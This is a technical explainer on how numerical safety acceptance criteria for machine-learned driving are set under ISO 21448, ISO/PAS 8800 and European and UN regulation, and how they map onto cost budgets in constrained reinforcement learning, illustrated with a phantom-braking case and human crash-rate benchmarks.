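# Quantitative acceptance criteria for machine-learned driving under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and their restatement as cost constraints on a driving policy

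## What the two standards cover and what a cost constraint is

Quantitative acceptance criteria for automated driving are numerical limits on how often a vehicle may cause a particular harm, such as one injury in a given number of driving hours. Car makers use them to argue that a driving function is safe enough for public traffic. ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in June 2022, provides a framework for that argument, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends it to components that use artificial intelligence. Both complement an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, has its own numerical limit, called a cost budget, which caps the average number of unwanted events a learned driving program may cause over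 one stretch of driving.

ISO 21448 carries legal weight in some places. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in it, and that German approval rules treat compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448.)

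### A car that brakes for a shadow

In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly while adaptive cruise control was on. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The closing notice, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 reports for a population of 695,000 cars, and no collisions. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and by 2025 the number of reports had fallen to 19 for the year. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. It did not conclude that shadows were the cause, and some of Tesla's data was consistent with a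 link to the company's switch, in mid-2021, from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

In a simplified version of the case, a car with a camera and a neural network is driving along a motorway on a clear afternoon. A bridge casts a dark, hard-edged shadow across the lane, the network classifies the shadow as a stationary object, and the car brakes hard. The camera, brakes and computer all work as designed, and the software has no programming errors.

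Whether needless braking hurts anyone depends largely on the traffic behind. The Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator and drove on. Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports of possible false emergency braking in Daimler trucks, including 24 that involved a crash and one that involved a death. These reports were still allegations when NHTSA stepped up its investigation that October, but they are reason enough to treat needless braking as more than an annoyance.

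### Failure rates for hardware

ISO 26262 concerns functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the developer rates each hazardous event by its severity, the driver's exposure to it, and its controllability, meaning the chance that the people involved can still avert harm. Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

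For random hardware failures, the level usually comes with a numerical target. These failures, such as a transistor burning out or a solder joint cracking, occur unpredictably during a part's life but follow a probability distribution. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives the targets as fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour at level D and fewer than $10^{-7}$ at levels C and B, though the target for B is only a recommendation. Level A has no target. Engineers usually count in FIT, failures per billion hours, so the target for level D is below 10 FIT. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a chip maker's note on the 2018 edition, presents the same figures as a "possible source" for a project's target and mentions an alternative method that evaluates each cause of failure separately.

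Meeting it is largely a matter of adding up the rates of undetected failures across the system. In the fault-tree paper's example, an electric power-steering system, the motor driver chip has an estimated failure rate of 28 FIT, nearly three times the whole allowance for level D. A check on the motor current detects an estimated 90% of those failures and cuts the power, which leaves 2.8 FIT undetected, plus a small term for the chance that the check itself has failed. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the same arithmetic as a budget: if a bought-in control unit uses 3 FIT, a level D function has 7 FIT left for the rest of its hardware.

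### Why the shadow has no failure rate of this kind

The bookkeeping works because parts of a given type fail at rates recorded in handbooks, and because engineers can often treat one part's failure as independent of another's. Neither condition holds for the network that mistook the shadow. Its error is systematic, meaning that it comes from how the developers specified, trained and tested the function, and it was present when the car left the factory. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) states that software in general does not wear out and that all its faults are systematic, so methods for random failures cannot determine its reliability.

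A network with fixed weights gives in effect the same output whenever it receives the same image. If the shadow of that bridge at four o'clock in October causes an error in one car, it will cause the same error in every car with the same software that passes at that hour, and again on the next sunny day. Replacing the computer would not correct the error. Adding a second identical computer is a good defence against a burnt-out transistor, but here it would run the same network and produce the same error.

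Bridges and low sun still turn up at some rate, so a fleet will brake needlessly a certain number of times per thousand hours. But that number depends on both the function and its surroundings, and it may double if the fleet moves to a sunnier region, even though the cars have not changed. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW argued the safety of its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) treat some perception errors as random events in this sense and estimate their probabilities from data. Probability therefore remains usable, but a component's error rate cannot be assumed to stay the same in a different car or on a different road.

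Werling and colleagues see a further obstacle in ISO 26262's principle that developers resolve every error they find. Suppose a car must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate that person to within one metre. No current perception system does this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. Developers can make these violations rarer but cannot eliminate them, so someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

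### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

That decision falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), which applies where safety depends on a vehicle's awareness of its situation and that awareness comes from complex sensors and algorithms. The standard covers emergency interventions and all degrees of automation from driver assistance to full self-driving. It excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Its definitions describe a chain from cause to harm, and the shadow case can provide an example of each link.

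The chain begins with a *functional insufficiency*, a gap in a function's specification or a limit of its performance that can lead to harm without any fault. The network's difficulty in telling shadows from objects is a limit of performance. If the developers had never listed bridge shadows among the things the car must cope with, that omission would be a gap in the specification. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a *triggering condition*, a specific condition in a driving scenario, activates it. Here, the low sun and the bridge are that condition. ISO gives a similar example, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

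The result is a *hazardous behaviour*, in this case braking for no reason. ISO does not define the term, although several of its definitions depend on it. Putze and colleagues show that the obvious definition would be circular, because it would explain hazardous behaviour through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which ISO already explains through hazardous behaviour. They propose starting from harm, meaning injury to people. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. This includes failures to act, such as not dropping back behind a truck with ice plates on its roof. Counting hazardous behaviours requires a rule for what to include, for instance braking above a certain force for longer than a certain time with nothing in the lane.

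For the needless braking to cause an injury, a van must be close behind and its driver must fail to stop or swerve in time. Only a fraction of needless brakings end in harm, so the injury rate and the braking rate have separate limits. The *acceptance criterion*, $A_H$, is the level of residual risk that the developer considers reasonable, here a maximum rate of injuries per hour or kilometre. The *tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour*, $R_{HB}$, is how often the car may brake needlessly and still meet that criterion. A *validation target*, $\tau$, is a value used to argue that the criterion is met, such as a number of test hours without a single needless braking. All three figures apply to an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the system is designed to drive. Excluding driving into low sun changes the domain, and therefore how often the insufficiency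 will matter.

ISO 21448 sets no value for any of these. One of its example acceptance criteria is one accident per X kilometres, where X is derived from traffic statistics but left unspecified. In another example, which uses no rate, the developer compares an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. Putze and colleagues found that the clauses on evaluating hazards, analysing insufficiencies and planning validation do not oblige the developer to quantify risk, although the standard names several rationales for a numerical criterion. A developer who chooses a number must justify it, and it can be very far from the hardware targets. For a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver, Werling and colleagues give one failure per 1,000 hours ($10^{-3}$ per hour) as an example of an acceptable rate. This is 100,000 times the hardware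 target at level D, and it is tolerable because a limiter keeps the steering gentle and the driver can correct it.

### How the three documents divide the work

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than a full International Standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also adds guidance on training data, testing, monitoring in service and deriving AI safety requirements, which an AI component inherits from the vehicle function it serves. Hazard analysis stays with the other two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a trained model and the AI system around it, and ISO 26262 to conventional components, even a pre-processing step within the AI system.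 ISO 21448 also applies when the function relies on complex sensors. In the shadow case, ISO 26262 would cover a flipped bit in the computer's memory, ISO 21448 covers the car's inability to tell a shadow from an obstacle, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the demands on the network and its training images.

Werling and colleagues question the usefulness of this division. They point out that a memory error, a programming bug, a misclassification and an inaccurate position estimate can all cause the same false braking. When there is no attentive driver to intervene, they see no reason to separate these causes in assessing danger at the vehicle level, and they consider the effort of keeping two frameworks consistent a drawback. They also identify a gap that neither newer document closes. ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that someone has already broken the vehicle-level criterion down into measurable requirements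 for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends such a breakdown for highly automated vehicles but is vague about how to do it.

### Policy, reward and cost

When the AI component decides how to drive, one candidate for such a measurable requirement comes from reinforcement learning. The learned component is a *policy*, $\pi$, which maps what the vehicle observes to actions such as steering, accelerating and braking. (ISO 21448 uses "driving policy" more broadly, for the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions of the vehicle.) Training proceeds in *episodes*, which are bounded runs of driving, usually in a simulator. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the policy chooses an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and action, which makes the set-up a Markov decision process. The designer attaches a *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$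 to each step, high for steady progress towards the destination, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a *cost* $c(s_t,a_t)$ with its own account, and a *cost budget* $d$. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

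where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy would produce. For the shadow, the designer could set $c=1$ at any step where the car begins to brake hard with nothing in its path, and $c=0$ otherwise. The sum then counts needless brakings in an episode, and $d$ caps their expected number.

Suppose a brisk policy earns an average reward of 100 per episode and brakes needlessly 0.02 times, while a cautious one earns 95 and brakes needlessly 0.004 times. With a budget of $d=0.005$, only the cautious policy qualifies, however much reward the brisk one earns. The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each needless braking. With a penalty of 100 the brisk policy scores higher, 98 to 94.6, but with a penalty of 1,000 the cautious one does, 91 to 80. The ranking changes at a penalty of about 310, which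 depends on how the designer scaled the reward and could not be derived from a safety argument. The budget is in events per episode, a unit that a safety engineer can work with. However, it limits only the average, so a policy can stay within it while braking needlessly at one particular bridge every time, as long as few episodes pass that bridge.

ISO 21448 leaves the developer to justify a numerical acceptance criterion, and the constrained problem needs a limit, $d$, set from outside before training can begin. It is unclear whether the criterion can serve as $d$, because the two limit different quantities. The criterion limits injuries per hour on real roads, which are so rare that a policy in training might never cause one, whereas $d$ limits the average total per episode of whatever the designer has chosen to count.

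## How an acceptance criterion is chosen

A developer may derive an acceptance criterion from one of several principles named in ISO 21448, known as risk acceptance rationales. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four: at least as good as an existing system (GAMAB, or GAME in a variant), positive risk balance, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and minimal endogenous mortality (MEM). Each rationale needs a benchmark, which is an existing event or quantity with which the developer compares the new risk. If a vehicle has several hazardous behaviours, the developer needs a separate derivation for each.

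The rationales can lead to very different numbers, as in the following invented example. A town of 100,000 people has 50,000 cars, each driven 400 hours a year, for a total of 20 million hours a year. Two people a year die in crashes, so the fatality rate with human drivers is $10^{-7}$ per hour. A manufacturer wants to replace all 50,000 cars with automated ones that last ten years.

### From a principle to a number

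GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", and comes from French railway practice. GAME changes the wording to "overall at least equivalent". According to Betschinske and colleagues, GAME uses accident statistics from the target market, while GAMAB uses the acceptance criterion of a comparable, established system. In the town, the statistics give a limit of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour.

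This works only if a comparable benchmark exists. A slow robot shuttle on a route that no bus ever served has no predecessor, so its developer must argue for a substitute. The limit will also be lax if the town's human drivers are unusually reckless, and a criterion copied from an older system repeats any mistake in that system's derivation. Finally, because the comparison is overall, one kind of harm can increase as long as another decreases by at least as much.

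Positive risk balance requires automated driving to reduce harm overall, so the developer has to estimate both the harm that the system prevents and the harm that it adds. An annex to ISO 21448 contains an example for automatic emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues read as a case of positive risk balance, although the standard does not label it as one. Emergency braking exists to prevent rear-end collisions, but a needless braking can cause one. The example therefore requires needless brakings to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions of human drivers. If $M$ is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and $A$ the number of rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

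$$B = \frac{M}{A}.$$

If $M$ is 500 billion kilometres and $A$ is 100,000 collisions (invented figures), $B$ is 5 million kilometres, and the system may brake needlessly at most once in that distance. The standard suggests a high estimate for $M$ and a low one for $A$, which makes the required distance longer. A safety factor can lengthen it further, and another factor corrects for collisions in which the driver ahead had good reason to brake.

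Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is too strict in one respect and too generous in another. Most needless brakings cause no collision, yet the example counts each one as if it did. No emergency braking system prevents every rear-end collision, so the benefit is smaller than the benchmark implies. Suppose the system prevents 40,000 of the 100,000 collisions and brakes needlessly 100,000 times. If one in ten needless brakings ends in a collision, the system causes 10,000 collisions, far fewer than it prevents. If half of them do, it causes 50,000, more than it prevents, although it meets the limit in both cases. The main weakness of the rationale is that the developer has to predict these proportions before the system is in traffic. The rationale also doesn't specify how large the improvement must be. In the town, a rate only 1% below $10^{-7}$ would be enough.

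ALARP, which comes from British safety law, requires the developer to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. It does not produce a rate by itself, and the data it uses are feasibility studies and prices. Suppose an extra radar costs €200 per car and lowers the fatality rate from $1.0\times10^{-7}$ to $0.8\times10^{-7}$ per hour. Over ten years the town's fleet drives 200 million hours, so the radar prevents four deaths for €10 million, or €2.5 million per death prevented. If the authorities value a prevented death at €3 million, the manufacturer must fit the radar. At €2,000 per radar, each prevented death costs €25 million, and the manufacturer can argue that the expense is out of proportion.

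The rate that results from ALARP depends on the price of radars, the value placed on a life and the meaning of "out of proportion". Two manufacturers can apply the method correctly and arrive at different rates, and a bad design may pass if it is expensive to improve, so regulators usually combine ALARP with a fixed upper limit. In reinforcement learning terms, ALARP resembles a penalty on each unwanted event more than a budget, because it sets the value of avoiding an event but not the allowed rate, which makes it hard to derive a cost budget $d$ from it.

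MEM, also from railway engineering, starts from the rate of death from internal causes, such as disease, at the age when that rate is lowest. The traditional figure, for children between about 5 and 15, is $2\times10^{-4}$ deaths per person per year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or $10^{-5}$, because a person is assumed to be exposed to many such systems at once. For the town's 100,000 people, this allows one death a year. Over 20 million hours of driving, that is a limit of $5\times10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, half the human rate.

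The conversion from persons to hours is the weak point. If the town had twice as many automated cars, each driven as much as before, the limit per hour would halve, even though no car had become more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that risk is spread evenly, but someone who works beside a busy road all day may exceed $10^{-5}$ while the average resident stays well below it. The factor of one twentieth is a convention, since nobody has counted the technical systems to which a resident is exposed.

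Betschinske and colleagues know of only one rationale outside the standard's list, "Effectively No Fleet Incidents", which Stellet and colleagues proposed. Taken literally, it asks for a rate so low that the whole fleet will probably never cause an incident. For a 90% chance of no fatal crash in the fleet's 200 million hours, the rate $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$e^{-\lambda\,\cdot\,2\times10^{8}} \ge 0.9,$$

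which gives about $5\times10^{-10}$ per hour, roughly 200 times stricter than the human rate. This is easy to explain to the public and very hard to demonstrate. It also favours small manufacturers: one with 5,000 cars instead of 50,000 would get a limit ten times looser, which is no comfort to a pedestrian in front of one of those cars.

The limits for the town thus range from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-10}$, and the standard lets the developer choose. It also permits a purely qualitative criterion, such as one that compares a steering nudge with a gust of side wind. Under ISO 21448, besides meeting any limit on average risk, no known scenario should pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Betschinske and colleagues call the average risk to society *macroscopic risk* and the risk in a single scenario *microscopic risk*. All the rates for the town are macroscopic, so a fleet could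 meet any of them while one street crossing remained unusually dangerous.

### The figure in European law

A developer who sets an acceptance criterion must also consider the applicable law, and one European regulation contains a number. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval (the official clearance of a vehicle type for the market) for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or run between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking.

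Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. The manufacturer must take into account, "where available", accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven manual vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote to "accident data" gives a figure that a manufacturer could consider, $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. That is one death per 10 million hours of driving, which would take one of the town's cars 25,000 years.

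The figure is indicative, aggregates all fatalities, and applies to the market introduction of systems in comparable transport services and situations. The manufacturer may use another metric or method if it shows that there is no unreasonable risk. Article 2 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. This definition is close to GAMAB because equal risk is enough, and it again concerns an average because it refers to the *overall* level.

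The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the figure, since Annex II, including point 7.1.1 and its footnote, stays as it was in 2022. The amendment revises several definitions and parts of Annex III. It also adds technical specifications for automated valet parking, so that manufacturers can sell cars with that function in unlimited numbers. Until then, driverless vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

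*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), voluntary guidance on these provisions from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats $10^{-7}$ as one example of how to use accident data. A manufacturer could equally count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries, collisions or impact energy as the metric. The guidance recommends a benchmark that fits the service: taxis for a robotaxi, buses for a shuttle and trucks for hub-to-hub transport. If no truly comparable data exist, the manufacturer may propose expert judgement to the approval authority instead.

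Ciuffo and colleagues' main reservation is that aggregate accident data do not separate competent and careful drivers from the rest, and people involved in fatal accidents are a particularly poor sample of careful ones. The data also do not show how many crashes the latest technology would have prevented. The figure of $10^{-7}$ therefore leaves out two of the three things that manufacturers are to consider, where they can, under point 7.1.1. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest a more ambitious threshold to make up for such gaps. They add that manufacturers may allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

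### Three ways to show that the threshold holds

Appendix 3 of the guidance describes three methods for comparing a system's residual risk with the threshold. They cover harm from functional insufficiencies, since engineers already have established methods for hardware failures. These insufficiencies tend to take effect in rare conditions, and Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up the residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions.

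With the first method, the manufacturer simulates short traffic scenarios, such as another car cutting in, and varies their details: speeds, distances, the angle of the sun. The simulation includes statistical models of the system's limitations, for example extra sensor noise in rain. Each result then receives a weight according to how often the scenario occurs in the operational design domain. If scenario $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per hour and leads on average to $p_i$ deaths per occurrence, the estimated fatality rate is

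$$R=\sum_i f_i\,p_i.$$

Suppose a car passes a bridge in low sun once every 50 hours, and the simulation predicts one death per million passes. These passes then contribute $0.02\times10^{-6}=2\times10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, a fifth of the total allowance of $10^{-7}$. Simulation covers far more situations than road testing in the same time, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the list of scenarios, their frequencies and the sensor models. The estimate omits the risk from any scenario missing from the list. Crash data, from which a manufacturer would take many of these inputs, are scarcest for the most severe events.

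The second method starts from complete recordings of test drives with the automated system. The manufacturer replays the recordings in simulation with a particular version of the software and estimates the number and severity of the collisions that version would have had. The replay also reveals moments in which the car stayed just within its pass criteria, and these become new scenarios for the first method. Because the recordings are of real traffic, they contain situations that nobody thought to list. However, they do not show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently. If the car braked in the recording but the new software does not brake, for example, the recorded driver behind still reacts to the braking.

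The third method uses only real driving and divides the criterion into parts that are easier to test. For example, a car may be designed to brake only if its camera and radar both report an obstacle. If each sensor mistakes a shadow for an obstacle in one out of 1,000 passes through a shadow, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in one pass out of a million. The manufacturer can measure an error rate of one in 1,000 on the road in reasonable time, whereas measuring one in a million would take about 1,000 times as long. The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, which the manufacturer has to establish from the system's architecture. A steel bridge can cast a dark shadow and also return a strong radar echo, so both sensors may err on the same pass, and multiplying their error rates then gives far too low a figure.

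### The competent and careful driver

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted rules that take a different approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, identifies the two instruments as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They apply to systems at Levels 3 to 5, from cars whose driver may look away but must take over on request to cars that need no driver. Some countries must still act before the rules bind there. Canada, for example, must first pass domestic regulation.

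Under these rules, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer demonstrates this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the January draft of the technical regulation, contrasts this with a single numerical pass mark. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that there are no fixed test procedures. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles' performance after release and show that their test environments are credible. A rate such as $10^{-7}$ could be part of the safety case, but the case would also need an argument connecting that rate to the standard of a competent and careful driver.

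According to Bennett Jones, a system may not rely on self-modifying, real-time learning. Under that wording, a manufacturer could still train a driving policy in simulation and release it with fixed weights, but could not let it keep learning by trial and reward in public traffic.

The comparison with a careful driver is older than the UN rules. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) finds it in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and in the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which requires safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the level of "careful and competent" human drivers. German law is less consistent. One clause in its implementing regulation compares the danger to people with the general risk typical of local traffic, while another requires test cases that show *greater* safety than human-driven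 vehicles. A third would withdraw a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", although they cannot be ruled out for any vehicle in traffic. Nolte and colleagues conclude that manufacturers face legal uncertainty in Germany because a residual risk that one clause accepts can breach another.

A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one, but how much stricter depends on which drivers count as careful. Suppose one of the town's two yearly deaths involves a drunk driver, and drunk drivers account for very few of the 20 million hours. Excluding them leaves one death in almost the same number of hours, so the benchmark falls from $10^{-7}$ to about $5\times10^{-8}$ deaths per hour. Excluding speeding and tired drivers would lower it further. Which drivers to exclude is a judgement, and accident records often lack the information needed to make it.

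A proposal for the official guidance leaves that judgement to the manufacturer. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a general, technology-neutral comparator, and the manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the concept, with allowance for national differences. The manufacturer may compare the system with a reference driver, such as a population of drivers selected from crash data, judge the system's behaviour against what a competent and careful person would do, or use both methods. The proposal does not presume that either is better. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document for the UN forum's session in November 2026.

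The two approaches can give different results for the same car. A competent and careful person almost never brakes hard for a shadow on a clear road, so a car that brakes hard for a bridge's shadow fails when judged by its behaviour. The same car may still pass when judged by its crash rate, because it avoids the crashes that the reference driver causes by drinking or falling asleep.

### Whether a lower average is enough

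The same disagreement lies behind the dispute over positive risk balance. The case for this criterion is that it saves lives. Suppose the automated fleet would reduce the town's deaths from 2 a year to 1.5. In a country of 80 million people with the same figures, that would be 400 fewer deaths a year, so delaying release by a year to improve the system would result in 400 more deaths. A regulator who insisted on the careful driver's rate of $5\times10^{-8}$ would keep this fleet, at $7.5\times10^{-8}$, off the road while human drivers continued at $10^{-7}$. The argument is strong if the estimate of 1.5 is right, but the manufacturer makes that estimate before release, when there is little direct evidence about deaths. If the true figure were 2.5, releasing the fleet would add 400 deaths a year across the country.

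Other objections would stand even if the estimate were perfect. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues that average risk can fall while risk shifts onto other people. Suppose 1.5 of the town's 2 yearly deaths are car occupants and 0.5 are pedestrians. With the automated fleet, occupant deaths fall to 0.5 and pedestrian deaths rise to 1.0. The total falls by a quarter, so the balance is positive, but the risk doubles for pedestrians, who did not choose the cars and gain little from them.

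Koopman also objects that judging safety by an average can excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use twenty years without an accident as a defense, because negligence depends on how carefully that person drove on that occasion. A fleet with a good overall record might still fail repeatedly in one situation that any attentive driver would handle. Nolte and colleagues report that, in a review of automotive safety standards, Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen wanted a definition of safety that goes beyond net physical or monetary harm. Their proposed concept of "loss" includes negative effects on society and the injury and death of animals.

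Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk already leave room for this. The usual technical definition combines the probability of harm with its severity, and limits harm to injury and damage to health, property or the environment. They would keep that structure but broaden harm to mean the violation of people's values, which can include mobility and obedience to the law as well as physical wellbeing. They think the term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. This is a fair answer on terminology, but it does not address Koopman's practical point, because averaging a broader kind of harm can be just as misleading as averaging deaths.

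Separate limits for each group of road users would expose the shift of risk onto pedestrians, and a constrained decision problem can express them as separate constraints. These limits would also keep that fleet off the road, and the town would lose half a life a year that the fleet would have saved. Anyone who supports them must therefore hold that a fair distribution of risk can matter more than a lower total. In practice, the manufacturer can often lessen this conflict by making the car drive more slowly near pedestrians, which reduces the risk to them. However, Nolte and colleagues note that overly cautious driving sacrifices mobility, which is the vehicle's purpose.

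Defenders of an average can also point out that European law does not rely on it alone. The 2022 regulation requires an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace, and a good fatality rate does not compensate for failing to do so. It also forbids manufacturers to put the protection of occupants ahead of the protection of people outside the vehicle. Ciuffo and colleagues treat the global threshold as a test of the risk that remains once the vehicle has met these explicit requirements. Koopman's objections are therefore weaker against the regulation as a whole than against a safety argument that consists of a single rate. They still partly apply to the regulation, because its explicit requirements cover only situations its drafters anticipated, and the rule about people outside the vehicle does not limit how often they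 may be killed.

The developer of the car that brakes at shadows can thus defend $A_H=10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour as a limit on total harm, provided that the comparison with human-driven vehicles is sound. But once drivers have reported the bridge, it is a known scenario, and under ISO 21448 the developer must judge the risk to anyone following closely there, however low the fleet's average risk is.

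## Measuring human crash risk as the reference

A limit such as $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour is only as sound as the human crash rate it is based on. That rate is the number of crashes of a given severity divided by the miles or hours that people drove, and both numbers must cover the same roads, vehicles and places. In the United States, the crash count usually comes from police reports and the mileage from highway agencies. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculates this rate for the whole country and for three counties with driverless taxis. The whole team works for Waymo, which runs such taxis, but they used only public data.

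The first decision is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.86 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.29 crashed vehicles per million miles, which is 78% higher. The vehicle rate is the right one for judging a fleet. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has also crashed once in 100 miles.

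Scanlon and colleagues found five earlier publications that compared a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator, compares a simulated driving system's $4.16\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile with $1.86\times10^{-6}$ for an average human driver, which equals the national rate of crashes. With the national rate of crashed vehicles, the system's rate would be about 1,300 times the human rate instead of about 2,200 times. The system is far worse than a human driver either way, but for a car close to human performance, the choice of human rate could reverse the verdict.

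Expressing risk per hour raises a further problem because the American sources record distance. The 42,514 road deaths of 2022 amount to 13.3 per billion miles. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that is $4\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, four times the indicative European figure. At 20 mph, it is $2.7\times10^{-7}$. A developer who converts a rate per mile to a rate per hour must therefore also justify the assumed speed.

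The table gives Scanlon and colleagues' rates for 2022, in crashed passenger vehicles per million miles on surface streets (roads other than highways and interstates). Maricopa County contains Phoenix.

| Severity of the crash | United States | Maricopa | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury, lower correction | 8.94 | 9.43 | 10.49 | 6.84 |
| Any damage or injury, higher correction | 19.8 | 21.0 | 17.6 | 13.8 |
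| Reported to police | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| Any reported injury | 1.21 | 1.24 | 3.98 | 1.54 |
| Any reported injury, corrected | 1.76 | 1.81 | 5.82 | 2.26 |
| Airbag deployed | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Death | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.024 |

### Crashes that nobody reports

The corrections in the table make up for crashes that never reach the police. People often settle minor crashes among themselves, whereas American operators of driverless cars had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, until NHTSA introduced a threshold in June 2025. If a share $u$ of crashes is missing from the records, the corrected count is

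$$N_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{N}{1-u}.$$

NHTSA estimates that 32% of non-fatal injury crashes go unreported, so correcting for them multiplies the reported count by about 1.5. For crashes with only property damage, its estimate is 60%, a factor of 2.5. A study that recorded ordinary people's driving with cameras and sensors gave a higher estimate of the unreported share, 84%, which is a factor of more than 6. This difference in estimates is why the first two rows of the table differ so much. A fleet with 12 crashes of any kind per million miles would be worse than American drivers under NHTSA's correction but better under the study's.

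Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing more severe crashes, such as those that deploy an airbag, because people report a larger share of them. Even so, a comparison with hospital records in San Francisco showed that 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians had no police report. Scanlon and colleagues do not correct their serious-injury rates for this underreporting, so the rates are probably too low. A developer who derives $A_H$ from them errs on the side of safety, because a lower rate makes the limit stricter.

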